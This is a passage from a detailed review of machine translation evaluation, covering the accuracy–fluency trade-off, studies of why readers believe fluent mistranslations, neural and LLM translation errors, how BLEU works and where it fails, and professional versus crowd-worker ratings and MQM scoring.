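Some of the mismatch may also come from topic rather than style. A perfect German translation of American news would mention Congress far more often than German newspapers do. A critic could use that difference to tell the translations from the newspapers, even if every sentence was flawless German, and the definition would count the translations as unnatural. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing a more suitable R for each subject area. But if they matched R to the source texts exactly, naturalness would depend on the sources again, which Flamich and colleagues want to rule out.

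### The test on WMT systems

To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 translations of each sentence in WMT's 2024 English–German test. They measured accuracy with chrF, which counts overlapping characters, and with COMET, a metric trained on human judgements. They measured naturalness with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. For each sentence, they then chose the translation with the best weighted sum of accuracy and naturalness, and they repeated this for a wide range of weights.

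The resulting curves fell and were concave, as the theorem predicts. However, this procedure would give that shape with any data, because putting more weight on naturalness can only move the choice towards candidates that are more natural and less accurate. The data could have produced a single point instead of a curve, if the same candidate had been best on both measures for every sentence, but that didn't happen. As Flamich and colleagues point out, the curves also overestimate what one system could achieve, because the procedure chooses the best candidate separately for each sentence. All the actual WMT systems scored below the curves.

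Flamich and colleagues also plotted the systems by human MQM scores for English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Among weaker systems, adequacy and fluency rose together. Among the best ones, higher adequacy tended to come with lower fluency, most visibly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. They judged this from the plots and gave no correlation or significance test. The top systems they highlighted were those on the frontier, which no other system beat on both scores. This selection would produce a trade-off even if the scores were random, because any system that another beat on both scores is excluded.

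Across all the systems in the same three tests, adequacy and fluency are positively correlated. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, report correlations of 0.72 for English–German, 0.55 for English–Spanish and 0.57 for Japanese–Chinese. In the 11 WMT datasets they examined, the correlation ranges from 0.08 to 0.81. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that about seven in ten pairs of systems rank in the same order on both scores.

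These results don't contradict the theorem, which limits only the best possible system at each level of naturalness. A system below the curve can improve in both accuracy and naturalness. *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* (2025) describes an English-to-Dutch system for literary texts, trained with rewards for both naturalness and preserved content. Its translations had a richer vocabulary and more features of human writing, with no loss of accuracy.

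### Two scores instead of one

Flamich and colleagues propose plotting each system's accuracy against its naturalness instead of ranking systems by a single number. Users could then choose, for example, a more accurate system for legal documents or a more natural one for novels. Lim and colleagues similarly suggest adding separate adequacy and fluency questions to WMT's cheaper ratings, as in 2016, because full MQM annotation is expensive.

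The case for scoring accuracy and naturalness separately is stronger than the case that they must conflict, and doesn't depend on it. A single overall score doesn't show whether a system's errors are in the meaning or only in the style, as with the hospital's aspirin instructions. That would be true even if someone could build a system that made neither kind of error.

Reporting two scores also has drawbacks. The scores depend on how evaluators sort errors into adequacy and fluency, which Shayegh and Kazemi describe as subjective. For example, Lim and colleagues counted terminology errors against adequacy, while Flamich and colleagues counted inappropriate or inconsistent terms against fluency. And unless one system scores better on both, choosing between systems requires deciding how much fluency a point of adequacy is worth. A single score already includes such a decision, although users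 may not notice it. With the penalties that Lim and colleagues used, a major fluency error subtracts 5 points, the same as a major adequacy error.

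## Why do readers believe fluent mistranslations?

A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge a translation's fluency but can only guess at its accuracy. "The patient should take aspirin before surgery" is good English, but an English-speaking nurse who can't read the German original has to guess whether it means the same thing. The nurse can go only by how fluent the sentence is and how plausible it is, meaning how well it fits with what the nurse already knows. A nurse who remembers that aspirin makes patients bleed more might question the instruction, but a relative reading it probably wouldn't.

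In *Machine Translation Believability* (2021), Martindale, Duh and Carpuat had 63 professional translators rate machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English, with 1,976 segments per language. The translators first saw only the English and rated its fluency and its believability, which was how far they agreed that its meaning was "likely to match the meaning of the original". Then they saw the source and rated adequacy.

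Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73). Martindale and colleagues labelled a segment fluent, believable or adequate if its average z-score for that quality was above zero. By that rule, the translators believed 93% of the fluent segments and 10% of the disfluent ones.

A halo effect may have inflated the 0.94 somewhat, because the translators rated fluency and believability together. They also knew Arabic, so they may have recognised the Arabic phrases behind some odd English, as Carroll's bilingual raters did with Russian, and believed sentences that other readers would doubt.

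The study also gives a figure of 22% for segments that were believable but inadequate. The table suggests that this is a share of all segments, but the text describes most inadequate translations as not believable. Both can't be right. For Arabic the figure is 26%, and 41% of the Arabic segments were inadequate, so if the 26% were a share of all segments, the translators would have believed 64% of the inadequate ones. The 22% makes more sense as a share of the inadequate segments. The published percentages then give these shares of all segments:

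| | Believed | Not believed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 43% | 9% | 52% |
| Inadequate | 11% | 37% | 48% |
| Total | 54% | 46% | 100% |

So a guess from the English alone was right about 80% of the time, and of the segments the translators believed, about one in five was inadequate. Believing fluent text is reasonable for a reader who has nothing else to go on. But the 11% isn't a general rate for how often machine translation misleads people, because "inadequate" here means roughly "worse than average for this set", and Martindale and colleagues chose systems they expected to produce many fluent errors.

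Plausibility explains some of the cases where belief and fluency differed. The translators rated "we need a human body. we should eat it." as fluent but correctly didn't believe it. They also disbelieved "I am the emperor of orange", but that translation was adequate. Plausibility seems to have improved their guesses only a little, since believability correlated with adequacy at 0.73 and fluency alone at 0.69.

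### The "good morning" arrest

Plausibility can also make a wrong translation more convincing. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in a West Bank settlement posted a Facebook photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer. The Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement, then released him after discovering the mistake during questioning.

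Magid (2017) reported in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* that the officers connected the translation with the bulldozer because attackers had used bulldozers before. Magid also repeated a report in the newspaper Haaretz that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police confirmed the mistaken arrest but would neither confirm nor deny the Haaretz account (The Express Tribune, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*, 2017).

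If that account is right, fluency probably influenced the officers less than the photo and their own expectations, which made the translation plausible. A caption of a few words gives a reader little grammar to judge. An Arabic speaker could have corrected the translation in seconds, but the officers apparently saw no reason to ask one.

### Does easy reading feel true?

The nurse and the police officers drew conclusions from clues. Some psychologists think ease of reading also affects belief more directly, because a statement that takes little effort to read feels true. They call this ease processing fluency. It is broader than the fluency of a translation, since a clear typeface also increases it.

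Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy ones true slightly more often. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and the effect of repetition is better established. Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The Truth About the Truth*, combined 51 studies and found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.39 or 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. But repeated statements are also more familiar, so ease of processing may not explain the whole increase.

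People seem to learn to associate ease of reading with truth. In *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007), Unkelbach had participants practice on statements that tended to be false when they were easy to read. Afterwards, the participants tended to judge easy-to-read statements false. Readers of translations rarely get such practice, because nobody tells them when they have believed a mistranslation.

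*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled a well-known experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that a hard-to-read font had no effect on how many trick maths questions people solved. The original experiment, with 40 students, had suggested that such a font makes people think more carefully. So printing doubtful translations in a hard-to-read font probably wouldn't make readers check them.

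These experiments didn't use translations, and participants mostly rated the truth of trivia they couldn't easily verify. An effect of under half a standard deviation is also too small to explain why the translators believed 93% of fluent segments and only 10% of disfluent ones. Ease of reading may contribute, but most of that gap probably comes from readers treating bad English as evidence of a bad translation.

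### What happens to trust after an error

In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) studied how readers respond when they can discover that a translation misled them. They recruited American adults online and obtained 89 usable responses. Each person saw five translated news passages, supposedly from the same system. For each passage, they rated their trust in the translation and in the system, then saw a human translation and could revise both ratings.

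The first three translations and the fifth were good. Everyone's fourth translation came from the same news passage, but 29 people saw a good translation, 32 a disfluent one, and 28 a misleading one that was fluent but had the wrong meaning. Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most. In an earlier study of a face-recognition aid, people lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one.

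The disfluent translation reduced trust in the system more than the misleading one did. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered with the next good one. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Seeing the human translation made no clear difference to trust in the misleading translation itself, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 after.

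The result may mean that people care more about style than meaning, but the pilot can't establish that. Martindale and Carpuat checked that participants had understood the misleading translation, but not that they had understood the human one, so some may not have noticed that the two contradicted each other. Participants also had nothing to lose by being misled, and they saw only one misleading example.

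The disfluent passage was also hard to understand. When participants were asked to pick between two opposite summaries of it, half of those who had answered the other questions correctly chose the wrong one, as expected from guessing. Some of the lost trust was therefore a sensible reaction to a text they had learned little from.

In a larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors saw four Spanish messages with English translations, two of which contained errors. For each message, they rated the translation, chose which of two photos matched the message, and found out whether they had chosen correctly, so believing a mistranslation had a small consequence. For example, "Había varias pantallas chicas" (there were several small screens)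 became "There were several girls in glasses", and the wrong photo showed a girl in glasses.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed disfluent translations but not inadequate ones. When an error in meaning pointed to the wrong photo, visitors with little or no Spanish chose correctly less often, while those with good Spanish did as well as usual.

Visitors also rated their willingness to use the tool again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 when errors in meaning had been harmless, 2.90 when they had pointed to the wrong photo, and 2.81 when the errors had been in fluency. The first figure was significantly higher than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. So people may be less willing to reuse a system once its errors in meaning have misled them, although the differences are small.

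One result doesn't fit the idea that readers rely on fluency. The 63 visitors with no Spanish didn't rate any type of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones, even disfluent ones such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol". English speakers had spotted these fluency errors when Xiao and colleagues tested the materials. With only about 21 such visitors in each of three groups, the study could easily have missed a real difference. But Xiao and colleagues suggest that these visitors relied on the translations because they couldn't assess them, not because they were sure the translations were right. Visitors with less Spanish were also less confident in their choices, which fits this explanation.

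That explanation is plausible for this task, because visitors had to choose a photo and even a doubtful translation was better than guessing. Acting on a translation therefore doesn't prove that the reader believes it. A warning that a translation may be wrong won't help much if the reader has no alternative, so researchers are also testing tools that help people check translations.

### Why neural translation made this worse

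Statistical systems, the standard before neural ones, assembled translations from words and phrases in existing ones, and often left unfamiliar words in the source language. Neural systems generate the whole sentence with a network trained on translated text. Their sentences usually read better, and can read well even when they don't convey the source's meaning.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems of both kinds on several narrow collections of German and English texts. They then tested them on material from the other collections, including the film subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" (look around you):

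| Training texts | Statistical system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Koran | And you see. | Take heed of your own souls. |
| Software | To Schaue by itself. | Switches to paused. |
| Law | In order to implement dich Schaue. | Sughum gravecorn. |

"Sughum gravecorn" shows that neural errors aren't always fluent. But "Take heed of your own souls" contains no sign of an error. The same problem can occur with a single rare word. For a German clause meaning that police closed in on a man, the statistical system produced "police einkesselte him" and the neural one produced "police stabbed him". Most readers would realise they hadn't understood the first version, but they might repeat the second as news.

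*Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) found that on unfamiliar kinds of text, statistical systems were mostly adequate but not fluent, while neural systems were mostly fluent but not adequate. Readers of statistical translations therefore still had some of the protection that readers had in the 1960s, when a translation that had lost the meaning usually read badly too.

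Facebook had announced a move to neural translation two months before the "good morning" arrest, according to International Business Times' *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post*. The announcement doesn't establish that the new system made the error.

Fluent but badly wrong translations were still rare. Martindale and Carpuat found 434 among 43,911 segments in the 2016 WMT submissions, or 0.99%. If such errors occurred at random at that rate, someone who read 100 segments would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

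In *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (2019), Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues used a program to look for fluent mistranslations in the output of 36 systems translating TED talks from six languages. It flagged less than 2% of each system's segments, but consistently more for neural systems than for statistical ones. One neural system translated a Chinese sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed". Further training on TED talks reduced the errors.

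The program was built to find extreme cases like that one, so it flagged a segment only if the segment had about as little in common with the reference as an unrelated sentence would. The aspirin mistranslation, which lacks just one word of the reference, would have passed as adequate. This probably explains much of the gap between the figure of under 2% and the 11% from the believability study, which used some of the same systems and talks but counted every translation of below-average adequacy.

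Researchers call a translation a hallucination if its content is detached from the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), by Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, linked some hallucinations to memorised training examples and others to mismatched sentence pairs in the training data. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), professional translators decided which translations were detached. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) counts 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors in the resulting collection. Hallucinations get more attention, but most of the wrong translations in the collection were still connected to the source. Some hallucinations, such as the same word repeated dozens of times, are also easy to notice.

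### Fluent errors in language models

Large language models make different errors. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's hallucinations were mostly text in the wrong language, extra text, or failed attempts to translate. A reader can easily spot a refusal or an opening like "Sure! Here is a possible translation", but small additions are harder to notice.

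In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe cases from their work at a translation company where the translation added information missing from the source. One English source mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea. The addition may have been correct, but the source sentence doesn't name the country. For a reader without the source, the name makes the translation clearer and more plausible. Vasileva and Sim point out that human translators also add explanations to help readers, so deleting everything without a counterpart in the source would remove some good translation too.

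There is little evidence on how often this happens. In one English–Italian test set, translators noted additions in 22 of 197 segments, but Vasileva and Sim assembled the set to study small additions, so 11% isn't a general rate. The company's quality estimation models, which score translations without a reference, missed some additions and rated those translations too highly.

*LQM* (2026) covers six language models translating between English and seven Arabic dialects. Annotators classed 60% of the errors they marked as mistranslations and another 7% as additions. The mistranslation category also included errors that fitted no other category. Because the percentages are shares of marked errors, they don't show how many translations were wrong or how many of the wrong ones read well.

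## What does BLEU measure, and where did it fail?

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to collect every time developers change a translation system. For most of the past two decades, developers have instead relied on BLEU, an automatic score that Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU measures how many words and word sequences a translation shares with one or more reference translations. It doesn't use the source text or represent meaning or grammar.

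### How the score works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words, for every n from one to four. The precision for each length is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. In lower case, the aspirin reference is "the patient should not take aspirin before surgery", and the translation is "the patient should take aspirin before surgery". All seven words of the translation occur in the reference, so the single-word precision is 7/7. Of its six two-word sequences, only "should take" is missing from the reference, which gives 5/6. The precisions for three and four words are 3/5 and 1/4.

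A translation gets credit for an n-gram only as many times as the reference contains it. Without this rule, called clipping, a system could output "the the the the" and get perfect single-word precision.

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product:

(7/7 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) ≈ 0.595

Precision alone would favour systems that translate only the parts they are sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the translation, c, and the length of the reference, r:

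BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is 7 and r is 8, so BP is about 0.867 and BLEU is 0.867 × 0.595, or about 0.52. A translation identical to a reference scores 1, the maximum. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and would call this 52 BLEU points.

Papineni (2002) explained that single-word matches account for adequacy and longer matches for fluency. Some variations on the aspirin sentence show how loose both connections are:

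| Translation | Precisions for 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | BLEU | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take aspirin before surgery | 7/7, 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 | 0.52 | Reversed |
| take aspirin before surgery the patient should | 7/7, 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 | 0.52 | Reversed |
| the patient should never take aspirin before surgery | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 | 0.50 | Correct |
| the patient should always take aspirin before surgery | 7/8, 5/7, 3/6, 1/5 | 0.50 | Reversed |
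| before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin | 4/9, 1/8, 0/7, 0/6 | 0 | Correct |
| the patient target before operation an aspirin takes | 4/8, 1/7, 0/6, 0/5 | 0 | Lost |

BLEU rewards a translation for using the reference's own wording. "Never" and "always" get the same score because neither word is in the reference. The most dangerous translation has perfect single-word precision, even though that measure is supposed to reflect adequacy. BLEU doesn't simply favour fluent text either. Swapping the two halves of that translation ruins the English without changing the score, and the fluent, correct sentence about avoiding aspirin scores no better than the garbled one.

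The zeros come from multiplying by a precision of zero. Programs that score single sentences usually avoid this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones. But BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where the program adds up the matches from all the sentences before calculating precision. Over hundreds of sentences, chance differences in wording partly even out, so the table shows how the calculation works rather than a typical result. Adding up the matches also hides rare errors, so a system that reversed one instruction in a thousand sentences would lose almost nothing.

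Using several references makes BLEU less strict about wording. Koehn (2011) printed ten human translations of one Chinese sentence, all different, as a typical example from a NIST test set. If the hospital added "before the operation the patient is to avoid aspirin" as a second reference, the score of that same sentence as a translation would rise from 0 to 1. The score of "the patient should take aspirin before surgery" would stay at 0.52, so extra references can raise the scores of good paraphrases but don't lower the score of a translation that drops "not". Extra references also cost money, and *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) noted that evaluators in recent years had used only one reference.

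### Equal scores for unequal translations

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) calculates how many different translations can get the same BLEU score. Suppose a translation has k words and b of its two-word sequences match a reference. Cutting it wherever two neighbouring words don't form a matching sequence leaves k − b pieces. Reordering the pieces breaks no matching sequence, so at least (k − b)! orders score as well as the original.

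One example came from a system in NIST's 2005 evaluation, which wrote that a prisoner "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". The full sentence has 18 words and punctuation marks, and 10 of its adjacent pairs match the four references. Keeping those pairs together leaves 8 blocks, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, orders without lowering the sentence's BLEU score. One of these orders begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". Since "when" and "taken" matched nothing in the references, the system could also have replaced them with "black" and "helicopters" without lowering the score. For some longer sentences, the number of orders exceeded 10^73.

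The calculation shows that a higher BLEU score can't guarantee a better translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues called the argument theoretical, and no real system shuffles its output like this. The number of reorderings that don't lower the score also falls as translations get closer to a reference. But the researchers found two cases where the problem affected real comparisons.

The first was the Arabic-to-English part of the same NIST evaluation. Human judges ranked one of the seven entries first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, without using the Arabic. The other six were fully automatic statistical systems, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch had written the description of the entry BLEU underrated and so wasn't neutral, but the ratings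 came from NIST.

One sentence reported that Iran's foreign minister would boycott a conference. The entry that people preferred had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where it had "meddling". The system ranked second by BLEU never said that the minister was staying away. Both had about the same number of matches:

| | Matches of 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Adequacy, two judges | Fluency, two judges |
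|---|---|---|---|
| Second by BLEU | 27, 20, 15, 10 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| First by human ratings | 24, 19, 15, 12 | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |

The better translation was also more fluent, so a preference for fluency can't explain BLEU's mistake. Nor can it explain BLEU's results across the whole evaluation. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in human scores that BLEU accounted for. Across all seven entries, R² was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Without the edited entry, it rose to 0.87 for adequacy and 0.74 for fluency, because BLEU worked well for the other six systems, which were built in much the same way.

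The second case involved Systran, a translation system that followed rules written by people. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared it with two statistical systems for translating French into English. They trained one on the full record of European Parliament debates, some 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on 1/64 of that record, an amount chosen to put its BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system for adequacy and fluency. Their ratings showed that Systran's translations were much better than its BLEU score suggested.

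The test sentences came from the same debates, though not from the part used for training. Unlike Systran, the statistical systems had therefore learned how parliamentary translators phrase things. That advantage probably explains much of the gap. It matters if the buyer wants text in that style, but it is weak evidence of which system conveys more of the meaning.

### How well does BLEU agree with people?

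Single failures don't show how often BLEU is wrong. For *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He counted a correlation of at least 0.85 as high and one from 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. He took these thresholds from medicine, where researchers ask whether a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's health.

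Most correlations between BLEU scores and human evaluations were medium or high for whole machine translation systems. They were poor for individual translated texts and for programs that write text from data instead of translating. Reiter concluded that BLEU was suitable for its original purpose of helping developers discard bad ideas quickly, but that a paper shouldn't use it as the main evidence that a new method works.

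Even for whole systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgments varied widely. In the WMT evaluations from 2007 to 2016, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 for German-to-English news and from −0.43 to 0.83 for English-to-German. Mathur and colleagues suggested that strong rule-based systems caused most of the low values up to 2012, because people rated their translations highly but BLEU gave them low scores. Some of the variation must also come from inconsistency in WMT's sentence rankings.

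A high correlation can also be misleading, because one very bad system is enough to produce it. Suppose four systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and BLEU scores of 30, 31, 31 and 30. The correlation is zero. Adding a fifth system, with a human score of 30 and a BLEU score of 10, raises it above 0.99, although BLEU is still useless for choosing among the first four.

Mathur and colleagues looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT results. They measured how far each system's human score lay from the median and removed the extreme cases:

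| Language pair | Systems removed | BLEU, before and after | ESIM, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2 of 22 | 0.97, 0.81 | 0.99, 0.93 |
| English–Kazakh | 2 of 11 | 0.85, 0.58 | 0.98, 0.90 |
| Gujarati–English | 1 of 11 | 0.83, 0.97 | 0.88, 0.99 |

ESIM, a metric trained on human ratings, had looked barely better than BLEU for English–German until the two bad systems were removed. YiSi-2, which compares the translation with the source, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so its apparent success there had depended entirely on those two systems. The Gujarati result moved in the opposite direction because most metrics had scored a bad system too highly. Removing that system hid the metrics' mistake, and Mathur and colleagues advised evaluators not to report only the corrected figure.

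They also examined the common belief that metrics stop working once systems become good. Correlations with human judgments were often low or negative for the best four systems, but they were just as erratic for other groups of four neighbouring systems. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of −1 for the top four systems but agreed perfectly with people about those ranked second to fifth. Four systems of nearly equal quality are too few to establish a correlation, whether the systems are good or bad.

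### Choosing between two systems

Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, and a correlation doesn't measure how often the better system gets the higher BLEU score. Mathur and colleagues therefore compared 1,362 pairs of systems. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, human raters still preferred one system in about half the pairs. When the difference was significant but no more than 3 points, raters saw no significant difference in more than half. Even at 3 to 5 points, raters judged about a quarter of the pairs to be of similar quality. Most papers at the time reported gains of 1 or 2 points, which corresponded to a real improvement about half the time.

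These figures may somewhat overstate BLEU's errors. A small difference between two systems can fail to reach significance, and more ratings would have revealed some of those differences. The other four metrics also made over half of each metric's errors. Mathur and colleagues took this as a sign of shared biases, but mistakes in the human scores would produce the same pattern.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, had far more data. Between 2018 and 2021 Microsoft had paid bilingual raters for 2.3 million direct assessments of 4,380 systems, in 232 translation directions. The raters saw the source and no reference, so they had no reason to share BLEU's preference for the reference's wording. For each pair of systems, Kocmi and colleagues checked whether a metric and the average human score favoured the same one:

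| Pairs compared | Number | BLEU correct | chrF correct | COMET correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 3,344 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Pairs with a significant human difference | 1,717 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Of these, parliamentary discussions | 78 | 61.5% | 57.7% | 93.6% |

BLEU favoured the worse system in 203 of the 1,717 clear cases, whereas guessing would do so in about half. The median margin in those 203 cases was 1.3 BLEU points, large enough for many researchers to have trusted it. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that BLEU and chrF did badly on the discussions because these metrics can't match hesitant speech with a polished reference.

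Kocmi and colleagues also asked whether such errors had held back Microsoft's own work. Its developers sent a new model for human evaluation only if its BLEU score had improved, so they would have dropped any better model with a lower score before anyone rated it. BLEU was right in 90.7% of the comparisons with other companies' systems, but in 99.4% of those between Microsoft's successive models. COMET was right in 98.4% and 98.1%, respectively. The researchers concluded that BLEU had probably led Microsoft to reject better models.

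The conclusion is likely, but the comparison adds little support for it. With 161 pairs of successive models, accuracies of 99.4% and 98.1% correspond to one error and three errors. Most other metrics also did better on these pairs, which suggests that the pairs were easier. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledged this explanation and called their evidence indirect, although their abstract presents the conclusion as shown. BLEU's error rate is a better argument. If BLEU gets about one clear comparison in eight wrong, a company that uses it as a filter will throw away some improvements.

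The organisers of WMT's metrics competition subtitled their 2022 report "Stop Using BLEU". The report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), ranked 20 metrics by their agreement with MQM annotations in three language pairs, covering news, social media, online shopping and customer conversations. BLEU came 19th, and last among the metrics that use a reference. MetricX XXL, a large language model further trained on human ratings, came first.

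Which metric did better depended on who supplied the human scores. MetricX XXL agreed with bilingual, mostly professional raters about which system was better in 86.2% of system pairs, compared with 70.7% for BLEU. With crowd workers, who compared translations into English with a reference, BLEU did slightly better, agreeing in 65.3% of pairs to MetricX XXL's 62.0%. Freitag and colleagues suspected that the crowd workers were quickly comparing wording, much as BLEU does. But the two groups rated different language pairs, so the difference in raters may not explain the whole reversal.

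### Why BLEU lasted

Papineni described BLEU as "cheap, fast, and good", and nobody disputed the first two. A computer can calculate BLEU in seconds for translations that took WMT's raters hundreds of hours to judge. BLEU also works in any language that has reference translations, and a developer can see exactly which matches produced a score. It is much harder to find out why a trained metric such as COMET gives a high score, and its scores may be unreliable for languages missing from its training. BLEU gives the same result every time if everyone splits the text into words the same way, but researchers often didn't until the standard program sacreBLEU appeared in 2018.

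BLEU was also good enough for much of what people used it for. Statistical systems of the 2000s made many errors that broke up word sequences, so fixing those errors usually produced more matches. Despite their criticism, Callison-Burch and colleagues recommended BLEU for tracking changes to one system, for comparing systems of similar design, and for tuning a system's settings until a better metric appeared. They objected to using it to compare systems of different kinds or to detect improvements that affect only a few sentences. They suggested revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped because they didn't raise BLEU scores, such as choosing between the senses of an ambiguous word.

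Researchers probably kept using BLEU more out of habit than because it was quick to compute and easy to inspect. The metric chrF is just as quick to compute and easy to inspect, and Kocmi and colleagues found no year in which BLEU had agreed with human judgments better than chrF did. But once every earlier paper had reported BLEU, a new paper needed it for comparison. Kocmi and colleagues cite a finding that almost 40% of machine translation papers from 2020 copied scores from other papers without recalculating them. They proposed that researchers publish their systems' translations so that anyone could score old systems with new metrics.

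*Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level* (2024) counted the metrics used in 345 papers from four recent years of two leading conferences. BLEU appeared in 341 papers (98.8%) and COMET in 10.4%. The search terms included "BLEU", which may have raised BLEU's count slightly. BLEU was also the most common metric in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of papers on generating text. Reiter had found that BLEU agreed poorly with human judgements on that task.

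There seems to be no similar count for 2025 or 2026, but BLEU is still in use. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports it because of the long record of earlier scores and because it reliably detects poor translations and large improvements. WMT kept BLEU as a baseline in 2025, and it did better than expected. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLEU scored 0.770 for agreement with people about which systems were better, ahead of 0.709 for the 2022 version of COMET. BLEU and COMET were level once the organisers left out systems whose developers had optimised them for metrics. GPT-4.1, the best of the language models used as judges, scored 0.849.

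Researchers could avoid many of these problems by checking their results with human raters, as both Reiter and Mathur et al. recommended, but most still don't. *Pearmut* (2026), which presents a tool for running such evaluations, classified 108 translation papers from three major conferences in 2025. Human evaluation was unnecessary for 27 of them, and only 26 of the other 81 included any.

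## Do professional translators reach different verdicts from crowd workers?

In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system's translations scored as well as those of professional translators. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who used direct assessment to score one sentence at a time without seeing the rest of the article.

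Two groups re-examined the claim that year. Samuel Läubli and two colleagues had professional translators choose between the machine translation and a human one, using only articles that journalists had written in Chinese. When the translators saw single sentences, they had no significant preference on adequacy but preferred the human version on fluency. When they saw whole articles, they preferred the human version on both. Some errors show up only across sentences, such as when a system translates the same name two ways.

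Antonio Toral and three colleagues compared professional translators with non-experts. The professionals agreed with one another more and separated human from machine translations more clearly. The team also examined where the test sentences came from. Half were originally written in English, so their Chinese "source" was itself a translation. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, and so easier for a machine to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the team found evidence against parity between human and machine translation.

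These results don't fit the idea that fluent prose had fooled the crowd workers. Professionals who saw isolated sentences also found the system about as adequate as a human translator. They faulted its fluency, which Microsoft had not asked its raters to judge. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), Läubli, Toral and others advised evaluators to use professional translators, whole documents and original source texts, and to score fluency as well as adequacy.

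### How MQM turns errors into a score

MQM, developed in two EU research projects, scores translations from the errors that annotators mark. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it to general machine translation and used it to compare professional translators with crowd workers.

Their annotators were professional translators who read each translated document next to its source. For every error, the annotator highlights the affected words, then chooses a type and a severity. The types fall into groups:

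- accuracy, which covers mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated text
- fluency, which covers grammar, spelling, punctuation, register and inconsistency
- terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats

Awkward phrasing counts as style, so a fluency score in MQM is narrower than fluency in the usual sense. A major error is an actual error of translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, and each error adds points, so a lower score is better:

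| Mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
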